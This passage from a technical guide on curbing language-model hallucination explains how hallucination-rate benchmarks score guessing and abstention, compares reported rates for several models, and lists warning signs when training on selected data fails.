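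Refusals of unanswerable questions belong in a separate count. Adding them to the total would reward a model for refusing everything, as Becker and colleagues' version of FActScore does.

### How much leading models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law and health, uses a penalty of 1 for its main score. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that are not fully correct, including partial answers and abstentions. This rate measures how readily a model guesses, not how often its answers are wrong. In the example above, model A's rate is 100% because it never abstains, and model B's is 27%.

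Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, 10 points more than Argon, so a model that guesses more often can still know more.

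These results are not evidence about data selection, because the models differ in size, pre-training, reinforcement learning and much else, and the test doesn't separate these influences.

An earlier comparison shows how the penalty affects model rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly with a hallucination rate of 15%, while GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly with a rate of 51%. Wrong answers therefore made up about 7.5% of Argon's responses and 19% of GPT-6 Astra's. With a penalty of 1, Argon scored 42 and GPT-6 Astra scored 43. With a penalty of 2, they would score about 35 and 25.

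Argon's rate of 15% came from an older version of the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) later removed questions that had become too easy and revised faulty ones, so the drop to 4% doesn't mean the model improved. Rates from different tests can be even further apart. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed its hallucination figure for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, while Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at about 50%.

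A developer can also change how much a model guesses without changing much of what it knows. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest rise in accuracy.

### Signs of failure

**Confidence rises after accuracy stalls.** The model may be memorising its training answers, or the data may contain too many facts the model already knew very well. If plain SFT shows the same pattern, the run is probably too long. If only the model trained on selected data shows it, the builder should restore some MaybeKnown examples or reduce any extra weight on likely tokens.

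**The model refuses easy questions.** Refusals on HighlyKnown questions usually point to wrong labels or too many "I don't know" targets.

**Answers get shorter but the error rate stays the same.** Suppose biographies shrink from 20 claims with 8 errors to 10 claims with 4. The model makes half as many false statements, but 40% of its claims are still wrong. It has probably learned to write less without learning which claims to leave out. Comparing the model with a random control like Newman and colleagues' would show whether the selection did more than shorten the answers.

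**The gains disappear outside the training domain.** The model may have learned which kinds of training questions tend to be hard, or the builder may have fitted a threshold to one dataset. If ECE improves on new subjects but AUROC does not, the model has probably just lowered its confidence on all questions, as happened with CalibSFT. More training questions from the same domain are unlikely to fix this, so the builder should add other subjects and keep at least one out of training for the next test.
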